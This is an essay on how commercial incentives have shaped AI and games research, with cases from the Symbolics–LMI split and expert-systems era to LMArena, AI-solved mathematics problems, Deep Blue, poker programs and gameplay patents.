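In the 1970s many AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language designed for working with symbols rather than numbers. Lisp ran slowly on ordinary computers, and fifteen researchers at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory shared a machine with about 2 megabytes of memory. Richard Greenblatt, Tom Knight and Jack Holloway therefore developed the Lisp machine, a computer for a single user.

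Around 1980 other organisations wanted to buy Lisp machines, and the group split over how to sell them. Greenblatt wanted to do without investors, take payment in advance from a first customer and grow slowly, with staff dividing their time between the company and the lab. Most of the others thought a hardware company needed capital and that Greenblatt could not run one. They founded Symbolics with Russell Noftsker, a former administrator of the lab, and raised millions of dollars. Greenblatt founded a rival, Lisp Machines Incorporated (LMI).

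The best-known accounts of how Symbolics and LMI were formed come from opposing sides. Richard Stallman, a programmer who joined neither company, gave his in *The Road to GNU* (1983) and again in a 2002 speech, *My Lisp Experiences and the Development of GNU Emacs*. Dan Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics, answered in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*.

| Point in dispute | Stallman | Weinreb |
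|---|---|---|
| Who left the lab | Symbolics hired all the programmers except Stallman and those at LMI | Symbolics hired four full-time staff and one part-timer |
| Why the lab emptied | Symbolics hired aggressively, then forced LMI's part-timers to leave MIT | The same people would have left for a single company |
| The software terms of 1982 | An ultimatum meant to destroy LMI | Part of a licence agreement that LMI had also signed |
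| Stallman's copying of Symbolics' features | It kept LMI in business | It made no difference to Symbolics |

The two accounts of who left the lab differ less than they seem to. The programmers were a small group, and Stallman says that the professors and students who remained did not know how to maintain the computers. The lab's main machine broke in February 1982, and nobody repaired it. But some skilled people had left before Symbolics existed, including Weinreb, who had taken a job elsewhere.

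The software terms came from an exchange that had suited both sides. *Symbolics, Inc*, a student history of the company by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports that Symbolics at first had no equipment. The MIT lab's director let Symbolics' employees keep using the lab's machines, and in return the lab could use Symbolics' software free of charge. An email from the time, reproduced in *Gems from really old lisp mailing lists*, confirms that MIT could use the software but not pass it on. The lab therefore had to choose which version to work on. According to Stallman, improvements to Symbolics' version would have helped only Symbolics, while both companies could use improvements to MIT's own version.

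The dispute changed what Stallman worked on, although he had no stake in Symbolics or LMI. He refused the new terms and spent about two years reproducing Symbolics' improvements for MIT and LMI. He would wait for Symbolics to describe a new feature, then write a compatible version, so the company's choice of features determined which problems he worked on. Weinreb dismisses these features as small additions, such as an editor command or a utility.

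In late 1983 Stallman announced a far more ambitious project, GNU, a free replacement for the entire Unix operating system. In a 1986 lecture at KTH in Sweden he blamed "commercialism" for the lab's destruction, and GNU was his response to it. Commercialism thus led him first to routine work and then to GNU, though no company paid him for either.

The engineers who left for Symbolics kept much of their academic freedom. Graylin and colleagues found that the research department set its own agenda and, to a large extent, the company's. David Moon, a leading engineer there, told them that one influential goal was to have fun trying out "relatively far-out ideas". The company built its own monitors, and its engineers wrote several window systems. In 1987 it spent twice the industry average on research and development.

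This freedom ended when product revenue fell from $101.6 million in the 1986 financial year to $55.6 million in 1988, as cheaper general-purpose computers became good enough to run Lisp. A Symbolics machine then cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while one from Sun Microsystems started at $14,000. Investors forced the company to delay or cancel projects, including a chip for a cheaper machine and software for running Lisp programs on Intel processors. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, managers direct scientists more closely as their work nears a product. At Symbolics, closer direction came only after the products had been on sale for years, and it came because the company was short of money.

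Weinreb's claim that the same programmers would have left the lab for a single company is plausible. By 1980 the Lisp machine worked, and much of the remaining work was engineering that a company could do better than a university. But Greenblatt's plan would have kept the programmers at the lab for part of the week, so how the company was organized probably mattered too.

Many of Symbolics' customers bought their machines with research funds from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, so the government helped to create the market that drew researchers out of the lab. Graylin and colleagues attribute much of this funding to the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, while Weinreb thinks it came from DARPA more generally.

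### Expert systems and the fear of a dark age

Symbolics sold many of its machines to people building expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. Large companies set up AI groups in the early 1980s to build these systems, and some researchers began to worry about the effect on their field. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a debate on this effect at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

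Roger Schank, a Yale professor who had founded companies himself, argued that business was drawing people away from science. He said that as he learned more about why the original problems of AI were hard, fewer people were working on them. Joining a start-up or doing contract work for a large company was, in his view, easier than organising a university laboratory. An official at the defence research agency had told him that it had more money for science than it had scientists to fund, because development jobs paid so much better.

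Schank worried most about students. He feared that newcomers would believe a doctorate meant "building another expert system". He had also heard, but had not checked, that the conference now accepted only finished work, which would have excluded the half-formed ideas that researchers used to argue about at such meetings.

He said that as AI founders learned more about making products, their products looked less and less like AI. His own company, for example, made educational software that used ideas from AI research but contained no AI. He did not object to such derivative work, as long as other people continued to do the science.

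The rest of the panel was more hopeful. Ron Ohlander of DARPA thought that scientists were filling engineering jobs because the industry had grown faster than the supply of engineers. He noted that companies had begun to train their own staff and that DARPA's budget for basic AI research was roughly steady. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, one of the few academics there without a business, guessed that a useful commercial system was 10 percent AI and 90 percent other work. He hoped that the other work would split off, leaving researchers to concentrate on the problems uncovered in the previous five years.

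Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, pointed out that practical work can also lead to fundamental questions. The engineer Sadi Carnot wanted to know how efficient a steam engine could be, and his work helped found thermodynamics. Such research, which aims at both use and understanding, belongs to Pasteur's quadrant. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built a successful expert system for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, saw no sharp boundary between doing AI science and building better software.

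Nobody on the panel offered figures, so the debate is evidence of what well-placed researchers believed was happening. Schank also objected to expert systems on scientific grounds and did not "much believe in" them. He thought a student who built one had chosen the wrong problem, whatever the reason. But a student who thought expert knowledge was the key to intelligence might have built the same system out of curiosity.

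Most of the shift Schank described came from people changing jobs, as in Babina and colleagues' study of federal funding cuts. New graduates went to companies, leaving fewer people to work on the older questions.

The boom also made research funding vulnerable to commercial disappointment. Schank predicted that executives who had spent millions on AI without results would complain to the Defense Department, and that research money would then dry up. Weinreb recalls a large backlash around 1988 and says that the agency cut its funding in the late 1980s. He blames academics as well as companies for overselling expert systems, so commerce was not the only cause. Still, researchers who had never worked on expert systems could lose grants because those systems had disappointed buyers.

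### Professors with two employers

Greenblatt's idea of splitting people's time between a company and a laboratory returned on a larger scale in the 2010s. In July 2018, Facebook (2018) announced new AI laboratories that would employ professors who kept their university posts, an arrangement known as dual affiliation. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, already worked this way with New York University, as Joelle Pineau did with McGill University. Fortune (2018) reported that one of the new recruits, Jessica Hodgins, would lead a Facebook laboratory in Pittsburgh while working part-time at Carnegie Mellon.

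A few weeks later three computer scientists, Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, attacked the practice in a blog post called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". They argued that it harmed students and held back research and innovation, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). LeCun spent 80 percent of his time at Facebook, a split that leaves a professor one day a week for teaching, supervision and independent research. By contrast, consulting for outside clients is usually limited to one day a week. Roche later found that doctoral students published less while their professors were involved in companies. This gives some support to the worry about students, although the finding is about professors who founded companies.

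Simon DeDeo, a Carnegie Mellon professor, gave Axios an example of how university and company researchers might choose different problems. A university researcher might ask how social media changes the way people think, while a researcher at a social network might ask whether people who post sad things then use the product for longer. Both would be studying mood and social media, so a count of papers by topic could easily group their work together.

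Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who had joined Facebook that year, replied that its researchers chose their own agendas and could publish results that reflected badly on the company. He also said he spent less time chasing grants and had far more data and computing power. Facebook compared dual affiliation to the way professors of medicine, law and business often work. According to GeekWire, LeCun denied that the company was raiding universities. Facebook said it avoided hiring too many people from any one faculty.

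The comparison with medicine is good evidence that a person can teach well while holding a second job. It is less useful for understanding how researchers choose problems, because a surgeon's patients do not usually have a stake in what the surgeon studies next. Malik's reply answers the charge that managers dictate topics, but a researcher who is free to choose may still prefer questions that are easy to answer with the company's data.

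In an interview published by CEO Interviews, LeCun said that people in universities and companies work under different assumptions, which "drives them to work on different topics". He regarded the two as complementary, since many good ideas come from public research and companies make them work at scale. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether one person can do both kinds of research without the company research displacing the university research.

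For some time, nobody had measured how ties with companies affect the choice of research problems. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (Patel, Rexford and colleagues, 2019), a report for the Computing Community Consortium, noted that closer ties might affect which topics professors and students pursue. It also listed a possible benefit, solving bigger problems than universities can solve alone, and called for studies of both.

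Yue (2023) examined AI researchers affiliated with both a university and a company. They produced more breakthrough papers, but their research moved towards their company's interests. The study adjusted for the researchers' quality and topics, which matters because companies offer such posts to people who are already doing outstanding work. It could not adjust for promising ideas known only to the researcher and the recruiter.

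Access to a company's computers may attract researchers to these posts as much as pay does. Public accounts of the posts contain little information about individual salaries, so it is hard to separate the two attractions.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, proposed that professors split their time evenly between university and industry. Despite criticism of dual affiliation, some universities have adopted something close to this. *The Industrialization of Academic Research*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the geophysicist Marcia McNutt held up the University of Washington's computer science department as a model because a large share of its faculty had half-time appointments.

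The best-known post of this kind ended in 2025, when LeCun left Facebook's parent company, Meta, to found a start-up while remaining at New York University. He had long doubted that large language models, in which Meta was investing heavily, could lead to human-like intelligence. A company can let a researcher choose problems freely for many years and still spend most of its money on a different approach.

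The prospect of a company job can also influence people who do not have one. In Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who previously worked at MIT, gave his impression that most people on his old floor at MIT had some thought of working for Anthropic in the future. He thought this could restrict their research agendas and the policies they recommended. In May 2026 he announced that he would never work for a large technology company.

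### Chatbot Arena becomes a company

Sometimes a research project becomes a business. Chatbot Arena began at Berkeley in 2023 as a way to compare language models. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The researchers turned the votes into a public ranking, which AI companies soon quoted when they released new models. In April 2025 the team announced that it would form a company, LMArena. A month later the company raised $100 million at a valuation of about $600 million, from investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office.

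Between those two announcements, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which argued that the ranking favoured large companies. They found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose which result to publish. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the voting data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received about 30 percent. Several authors worked for Cohere, whose own models appeared in the ranking.

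If a company privately tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would gradually remove this error, but not an advantage gained by learning what voters like, such as a friendly tone or a long answer.

LMArena replied that any developer could test unreleased models, that this policy was public, and that it was not unfair for some companies to choose to run more tests. It also disputed some of the study's figures. Early testing has a legitimate use because it shows developers which version people prefer before they release one.

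The main research question of LMArena's founders hardly changed when they formed a company. Since 2023 they had studied which answers people prefer, and they had begun extending their method to tasks such as web programming before they raised any money. The change in who paid for the work was clearer, because later in 2025 LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers, including companies whose models it ranked. These customers have good reason to pay for information about what users like, but less reason to pay for research on whether users' votes favor accurate answers.

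The company's commercial interest could keep its researchers on the original question for longer than scientific interest would, though nobody has shown that it did. The company may also have been founded simply to keep the research going. A free service that runs dozens of expensive models for millions of visitors costs far more than a typical university grant covers, and without investors or sponsors the researchers might have had to abandon the question. The influence on other laboratories may be greater, because developers who want a high rank have a reason to work on whatever pleases the voters.

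### Famous mathematical problems as showpieces

Companies have also promoted AI by solving famously difficult problems, as IBM once did with chess. Mathematics offers many such problems, and by 2026 AI systems could solve some that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, discussed the consequences at the International Congress of Mathematicians that July. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he told his colleagues that they needed to start asking philosophical questions about the goals and values of their field.

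In September Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, mathematicians want understanding, and a solution is only a proxy for it.

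The complaint resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Solved problems are easy to count but understanding is hard to measure, so an organisation that rewards solutions may get less of the understanding that used to come with them. Failed nineteenth-century attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem helped to produce much of modern algebraic number theory, but a company that wanted a quick, correct proof would have had little reason to value them.

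Other mathematicians had raised related objections in the Leiden Declaration of June 2026. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, wrote that company publicity was promoting a distorted picture of the field's priorities. The declaration warned of "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what AI products can do, The Next Web reported. It also asked companies to meet the same standards as academic researchers, according to the University of Edinburgh. These objections mainly concern how companies describe results, whereas the medallists objected to how companies choose problems.

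Companies have reasonable grounds for choosing famous unsolved problems. Experts already agree that these problems are hard, and a model cannot have memorised an answer that did not exist. A computer can also check a proof if someone writes it in a suitable language. The results can matter to mathematics, too. In October 2026, a month after the statement, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures in the same area. OpenAI released both an ordinary version and one that a proof checker had verified, which gives mathematicians a chance to understand the argument for themselves.

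A company earns no royalties from a proof, but it can use the proof to advertise the model that found it to customers, investors and possible recruits. According to kubuondr (2026), one of the 2026 Fields medallists left academia for OpenAI on the day of the award. A company that wants this kind of attention has good reason to attempt the hardest problems it can find, so commerce probably doesn't always make research less ambitious.

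It also fits the prediction of Banal-Estañol and Macho-Stadler that commercial rewards favour risky projects when researchers can drop their failures. Suppose a model has an independent 5 percent chance of solving each of 20 famous problems. The company then has a 64 percent chance of solving at least one, and it need not mention the other attempts. A doctoral student who spends four years on one of the same problems takes a much greater risk.

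It is harder to judge whether this incentive encourages fundamental research. A problem can serve as a showpiece only if people have already heard of it, so the incentive gives researchers little reason to work on questions that nobody has asked yet or theories that take years to prove useful. In mathematics, fame is often a good sign of depth, since problems tend to become famous when many other results depend on them. Fame is a less reliable sign for puzzles that are known mainly because they are easy to state.

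Mathematicians were drawn to famous problems long before AI companies took an interest. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each for seven of them since 2000. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, told Quanta Magazine that he most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so (*Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, 2026). He too worries about the future of the field. The companies may therefore have copied mathematicians' own ranking of problems and added enough computing power to work through it much faster.

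## Case histories from games research

IBM used chess for advertising nearly thirty years before AI companies used mathematical proofs to advertise their models. In May 1997 its computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue grew out of a student project, and the student had given up a more marketable project to start it.

### Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu went to Carnegie Mellon University to study chip design. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), he recalls that he first planned a thesis on a chip that would help printers produce complicated Chinese characters. He thought there would be a market for it, and he says, "I was interested in money." In 1985 a team at the university asked him to help with its chess machine, which used a separate chip for each of the board's 64 squares. Hsu came to believe that a single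 chip could do the work of all 64, and quarrelled with the team's leader over it. He spent a month in Taiwan deciding whether to build the chip himself, and decided to build it because he might never get another chance at "making history".

Hsu wanted to know what speed alone could achieve. In *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999), he says one of his original goals was to make a machine like Belle, a strong chess computer from Bell Labs, about a thousand times faster. Experiments with Belle had suggested that looking one move further ahead was worth about 200 rating points. Belle was about 800 points below the world champion, so it needed to look four moves further to close the gap. Each extra move multiplies the positions to examine by about six, so four multiply them by about 1,300. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second, and by 1997 Deep Blue examined 200 million, or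 1,250 times as many.

IBM already knew the publicity value of a chess machine when it hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell in 1989, according to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*. The company and the researchers both wanted to beat the champion. That goal affected how the team spent its time after Kasparov won a first match in 1996. Hsu and his colleagues decided that speed was not enough, and a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, worked with them full time to find gaps in the machine's knowledge. Chess books advise players to put their rooks on an open file, a column with no pawns in the way. Benjamin explained that it can be better to line up pieces behind a closed file and open it at the best moment. Hsu built a bonus for this into the new chip, and Deep Blue used the idea when it won the second game of the 1997 match.

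Work of this kind made the machine better at chess but had little use elsewhere. Hsu said that the general design, in which special chips do the heaviest calculations for an ordinary computer, could be used for other problems, but the chess chips themselves could not. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that IBM apparently also brought in Gerald Tesauro, whose backgammon program had learned by playing against itself, to help adjust how the machine evaluated positions. The match therefore took some time from a researcher known for a more general method.

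IBM estimated that it received $500 million of free publicity from the 1997 match, twice its estimate for 1996. The prize fund was $1.1 million, so the match was cheap advertising even if IBM's estimate was several times too high. IBM's share price also rose by more than $10 to a record, but this is weaker evidence because it could have risen for other reasons.

Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch, but IBM refused. By October 1997 it had assigned Deep Blue to financial and medical data, as Keene (1997) reported in *Blue funk*. A spokesperson said, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on." Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess, and that Deep Blue had yet to show it could beat other leading grandmasters. More games would have helped settle the question. But IBM had much more to lose from a defeat than to gain from a second victory, and Hsu thought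 the press would have found another match less interesting.

The project therefore seems to have stopped because its publicity value had run out, although scientific questions remained open. The loss to science was probably modest. Hsu told the museum that by 2005 Kasparov and his successor Vladimir Kramnik were failing to beat programs on ordinary PCs.

Hsu tried to continue without IBM. While still at IBM, he had given a talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, whose last topic was whether a PC could be world champion. He left in October 1999. Gasch (1999), who heard him speak, reported in *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft* that a week later Hsu was looking for private backers for a chess card that would fit into a PC and play Kasparov in 2001 or 2002. *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000) reported that Hsu published an open letter in January 2000 saying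 that Kasparov had backed away from a match.

According to the biographical entry *Hsu, Feng-Hsiung 1959-*, he then worked at a Compaq research laboratory in California, and later on mobile computing at Microsoft Research Asia. He said he had moved away from big projects towards problems that were less complicated, took less time and interested him just as much. He put this down to how hard Deep Blue had been to design, and did not mention money.

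### Libratus and Pluribus

Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, built companies on his games research. In January 2017 Libratus, a program he had written with his doctoral student Noam Brown, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. Poker players have to act without knowing their opponents' cards. Bidders, negotiators and military planners also have to act on incomplete information, so the methods behind Libratus had a market well beyond card games. Sandholm founded Strategic Machine to sell them for civilian uses and Strategy Robot for defence. *Wired* reported in 2019 that Strategy Robot had a US Army contract worth up to $10 million.

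Sandholm's group had worked on poker for about a decade before he founded these companies, so they cannot explain why he chose it. But he had started a company in the 1990s based on his auction research, so he knew such work could sell. The group did not turn to safer problems after he founded the later companies. In two-player poker, a program that finds what game theorists call an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever its opponent does, but there is no such guarantee with more players. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, nevertheless beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019.

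The companies had a clearer effect on who else could build on the work. In their *Science* paper on Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm disclosed ownership interests in both companies. The companies held an exclusive licence to the laboratory's earlier game-solving code, which made up most of Pluribus. Training the program took eight days on one server and would have cost about $150 at cloud prices, so a small university group could have afforded to repeat the experiment and extend it. However, the group would have had to write the software again from the published description.

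The paper gives a separate reason for withholding the code. People play poker online for money, and the authors judged that the risk of releasing a program this strong outweighed the benefits. In 2020 Brown, who had joined Facebook, and his colleagues withheld the poker code of a later program, ReBeL, partly because it would make cheating easier, but they released a version that played Liar's Dice. This suggests that the worry about cheating was sincere, and that it justified withholding a finished poker player but not general methods for games with hidden information. For an economist who wanted Sandholm's code to study auctions, the exclusive licence would have been the bigger obstacle.

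### NaturalMotion and modl.ai

As a doctoral student at Oxford, Torsten Reil began to simulate how a nervous system might evolve the ability to walk. He gave virtual bodies small neural networks, kept the networks whose bodies walked best, varied them at random and tried again. In 2001 he and Colm Massey founded NaturalMotion to sell animation software based on this research. Most games replay recorded movements, but the company's best-known product, Euphoria, calculates how a character's body would react to a blow or a fall. Rockstar used it in *Grand Theft Auto IV* in 2008.

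By then the problem had changed. A biologist might ask how walking evolved, while a studio wants a convincing stumble that a console can calculate in real time and a designer can adjust. The studio's problem may be just as hard, but solving it explains less about animals. The company later moved further from the research by making its own mobile games, including the hit *CSR Racing*. Zynga bought the company in 2014 for about $527 million. A car-racing game needs no simulated walkers, so the price probably reflected the mobile games more than the work at Oxford. This fits Aghion and colleagues' prediction that companies drop research that is too far from a sale. It is less clear what Oxford lost, because Reil might have left research anyway.

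Julian Togelius of New York University and Georgios Yannakakis of the University of Malta, two of the best-known researchers on AI in video games, founded modl.ai with several colleagues to automate game testing. The founders kept their university posts. They also patented a method of game development. In *Choose Your Weapon*, Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) weigh the options for academics who cannot match the computing budgets of large AI companies, including founding a start-up. A founder gets data from real products, a demanding test of whether an algorithm works, and usually more computing power than a university laboratory has.

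They are just as frank about the limits. Many good research ideas cannot become products, and others take too long. A start-up needs something that works, and preferably some customers, before its next funding round in about two years, so most start-ups "do development rather than research". A first investment of a few million dollars also has to cover proper salaries, which leaves too little for experiments on the scale of OpenAI's. The funding deadline makes risky projects less attractive, as in the earlier example of a founder who could afford only one attempt.

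Both men publish many more papers with their university teams than with modl.ai, but they think they influence the games industry more directly through the company. Dividing their time this way lets them work on problems that will sell at the company and on problems that interest them at the university. Their account does not show how separate these choices remain, since a founder may also favour university projects that could later help the company.

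Togelius has since joined a second start-up, End of One, as head of AI. It builds AI for finance, which he called "just another game" in a 2026 interview, Mobile Dev Memo's *AI and video games (with Julian Togelius)*. He said that nobody in finance has enough data to learn a strategy for the whole market, so firms pick a small part of it, such as one type of option, and use simple models that they can retrain quickly. Commercial work therefore favours narrow problems, while his academic interests include programs that can play many different games. But he said that AI researchers do much the same when they study only Go or *Super Mario Bros.*, so the market is not the only reason for narrow work.

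He also advises Unity, which makes software for building games, as a member of its AI Council. In the interview, he gave no example of the council's work changing his research.

### TrueSkill and the Nemesis system

Microsoft needed a way to match players on Xbox Live, its online gaming service, after they had played only a few games. The Elo system used in chess rates one player against another, but Xbox games often involved teams or several separate players. Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel, at Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, solved the problem with TrueSkill, which estimates each player's skill and records how uncertain that estimate is.

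A newcomer starts with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3. With the usual settings, if she beats another newcomer, her estimate rises to about 29.4 and her opponent's falls to about 20.6. The uncertainty falls to about 7.2 for both, because the result provides information about both players. The cautious rating is the estimate minus three times the uncertainty, so the winner's rises from 0 to about 8. A surprising result changes the estimates more than an expected one, and a well-established player's estimate moves less than a newcomer's.

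An exact calculation would have been impractical, so the researchers adapted an approximation from Minka's doctoral thesis. Colleagues at Microsoft later used similar mathematics to predict which advertisements users of its search engine would click. The problem came from a product, but the solution was of wider scientific interest, which fits Stokes's argument that useful research need not be shallow.

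Microsoft published the TrueSkill rating method in 2006 and also patented it. Researchers could study TrueSkill and use it in experiments, but other companies needed permission to put it in their games. Volunteers later wrote OpenSkill, a free rating library they promote partly as an alternative without Microsoft's restrictions. The library draws on a method that Ruby Weng and Chih-Jen Lin published in 2011. Weng and Lin wanted simpler and faster calculations, so their work is not evidence that the patents redirected research. The patents seem mainly to have affected which method programmers could build into products. The normal 20-year term of the first patent ended in 2025.

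Warner Bros. holds a patent on the "Nemesis" system from *Middle-earth: Shadow of Mordor* (2014), in which enemies remember their encounters with the player. An orc who kills the player's character may be promoted and boast about it when they next meet, and one who survives a fight may return with scars. Warner Bros. applied for the patent in 2016, received it in 2021 and can enforce it until about 2036. The company used the system in one sequel. In 2025 it closed Monolith, the studio that created the system, and cancelled a *Wonder Woman* game that was going to include it.

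The owner has therefore stopped developing the idea for now, and anyone else who wants to use the same system needs a licence. Other studios can still make enemies with memories, because the patent covers a particular combination of features and not the general idea. In 2019, for example, *Warframe* introduced personal enemies that grow stronger over time. There are few close imitations, perhaps because the patent deters designers, but the system also needs many characters, voice recordings and animations, and that expense would put off many studios even without a patent. The patent probably matters even less to university researchers, if they ignore patents as readily as the biomedical researchers whom Walsh and colleagues surveyed.

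### How common gameplay patents are

In *Patenting Video Gameplay* (2026), Schwartz made the first systematic count of American patents on features that players experience directly, such as the Nemesis system. Schwartz labelled 400 video-game patents by hand and used half of them to train a program to recognise gameplay patents. On the other half, the program scored 71 percent on a measure that combines how many gameplay patents it finds with how often it is right. Earlier definitions, based on keywords or a single patent category, scored 17 percent or less. The count would probably leave out a rating system such as TrueSkill, because it works behind the scenes.

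By this estimate, companies filed 385 successful applications for gameplay patents in 2022, about one for every $475 million of games revenue, compared with one for every $5 million for software in general. Gameplay patents therefore look about 95 times rarer relative to revenue, but most of the cost of a large game goes on art, sound and other content. *Hogwarts Legacy*, the best-selling game of 2023, credits about 3,500 people, of whom some 300 are engineers. If we count only the engineers' share of games revenue, the gap falls to about eight times. The real gap is probably somewhat larger, because software companies also employ many people who are not engineers.

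The number of gameplay patents fell relative to revenue after 2014, when the US Supreme Court made software harder to patent, and has stayed low. Schwartz concludes that companies either invented less or had less faith in patents, but the data do not show which. A count of patents also cannot show how many designers avoided an idea because someone else had patented it.

The best-known complaint of that kind concerns a patent that Namco applied for in 1995. Early PlayStation games loaded slowly, so Namco let people play the old arcade game *Galaxian* while they waited for *Ridge Racer*. Critics blamed the patent for twenty years of dull loading screens, and some expected a burst of new ideas when it expired in 2015, but few games then used the technique. Schwartz points out that this does not prove the patent was harmless, because consoles by then loaded games too quickly for players to fit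 in a second one. Other studios had also found ways to avoid the patent, such as letting players practise moves with their own character during loading. The patent probably restricted some designs, but there is no sign that it changed anyone's research.

Weak patent protection may have influenced game design more than the patents did. Schwartz cites the legal scholar BJ Ard, who argues that large studios spend on detailed graphics and huge worlds because these are expensive to copy, and neglect new kinds of play because anyone can imitate them. If Ard is right, weak protection may also have affected research indirectly, since many researchers look for ways to generate graphics and worlds automatically.

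Schwartz expects AI to make graphics and large worlds cheap to copy as well, which would remove the protection studios now rely on. He therefore proposes allowing patents on gameplay that depends on a new object within the virtual world, much as American law allows a patent on a board game with a new physical piece. Such patents would reward invention without giving anyone control of a general rule. It is uncertain whether they would lead to more inventive games, because nobody can tell how many existing inventions would have appeared without a patent.

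### Disagreements among games researchers

Togelius (2014), in *Why academics and game industry don't collaborate on AI*, wrote that games companies paid for no university research, which would remove one way for their interests to influence it. A games studio depends on its next release, whereas a car maker may plan 20 years ahead. Studios also keep their code and data secret, and universities give researchers little credit for turning a prototype into something that a studio can use. Togelius wrote that researchers want to do "crazy long-term stuff" and developers want "safe short-term stuff", but he thought these interests could complement each other. He suggested student internships and confidential access to data, and urged researchers to lead rather than follow by making games of their own.

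Cook also wants researchers to make games, but argues that commercial priorities influence their work even when no company funds it. Public funders favour work that industry can apply, and large studios are the partners best able to take part. Solo developers with no budget get little attention. Cook (2021), in *The Social Responsibility of Game AI*, notes that Steam, the main shop for PC games, had listed 50,000 games by February of that year, while the more open site itch.io hosted more than 370,000, nearly all of them free. Most of those games have few players, so the comparison overstates their importance to players, but it supports his point that researchers who equate game developers with large companies overlook most of the people who make games.

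Cook proposes that conferences create special tracks for research that runs on very limited hardware, and require authors to say how their work might affect jobs and the tracking of players. He doubts the common claim that automation will spare developers tedious work, because studios have used faster tools to make bigger games with bigger teams. Togelius, by contrast, said in the 2026 interview that AI could make parts of game development more efficient, and that he wanted better games sooner.

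In the 2022 paper, Cook gives examples of how commercial incentives might change research. Researchers who model players' behaviour could turn from what people enjoy to what they will pay for. Someone with an ambitious program for generating game levels might cut it down until it was reliable enough to sell. Academics who solve one company's problem can come to resemble private consultants, with little benefit to the rest of the field. These examples are plausible, and they are the most direct statement of the worry about games research. However, Cook does not document a case in which a patent, a company or a fee had such an effect.

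Cook also suspects that insecure jobs make researchers cautious. Many who study level generation use *Super Mario Bros.*, and he asks whether they choose it because it is the best way forward or because it reliably leads to publishable results. He accepts that a common test makes results easier to compare. Togelius, who helped start a *Mario* AI competition in 2009, compares the game to the fruit fly in genetics, a simple case that many laboratories can share. He said in 2026 that it still posed unsolved problems, such as playing unfamiliar levels reliably without a simulator to plan ahead in. The same researcher could choose the game both because it reliably leads to publications and because it poses deep problems.

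Togelius and Yannakakis see universities' main advantage as the freedom to try things that probably won't work, or that companies would find embarrassing. One example is a writing assistant that completes sentences in the style of Chuck Tingle, who writes absurd erotic satire. It was meant to show that ordinary assistants also impose a style. They recall that the automatic generation of game content was an obscure subject when they took it up, and later helped other AI researchers train more adaptable programs. This is a good example of an unfashionable problem that proved useful, although researchers whose subjects stayed obscure are less likely to tell their stories.

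*The Future of Games in Society*, a report by Drachen, Pirker and Nacke on a 2025 workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, calls for closer and more formal ties between researchers and industry. The participants blamed the gap between the two on conflicting timetables, unequal power and a lack of trust. They also said that companies' pursuit of profit restricts researchers' independence and access to players' data. They proposed joint appointments, fellowships and shared platforms, as well as research results that fit the industry's timetable and production needs.

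That last proposal is hard to reconcile with Togelius and Yannakakis's advice. A researcher who has to deliver something before a studio's next release cannot easily spend five years on an idea that may fail. Cook's work suggests another difficulty, since hobbyists, unlike large companies, cannot afford joint appointments. The workshop's participants recognised, though, that informal networks already exclude smaller studios, and they wanted public policy and ethical standards to balance commercial interests.

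The accounts also differ on who leads the field. Drachen and colleagues say leadership has moved from universities to industry. Togelius and Yannakakis, however, wrote in 2023 that few large companies were putting serious effort into modern AI for games, which is one reason the two researchers chose the subject. The difference probably comes from what each group studies. Studying how millions of people behave in games requires data that only companies have, but a small laboratory can invent a new way to generate levels on its own.

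Players' dislike of AI has since given studios a new reason to stay away from it. Togelius said in 2026 that speakers had become harder to find for the summer school on game AI he helps run, because some companies did not want players to associate them with the technology. He feared that studios would avoid experiments with characters, places and stories that a game creates during play, the part of the subject that interests him most. University researchers can still work on these problems, but may have trouble finding a studio to test the results in a commercial game.

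## Evidence on conflicts of interest and disclosure

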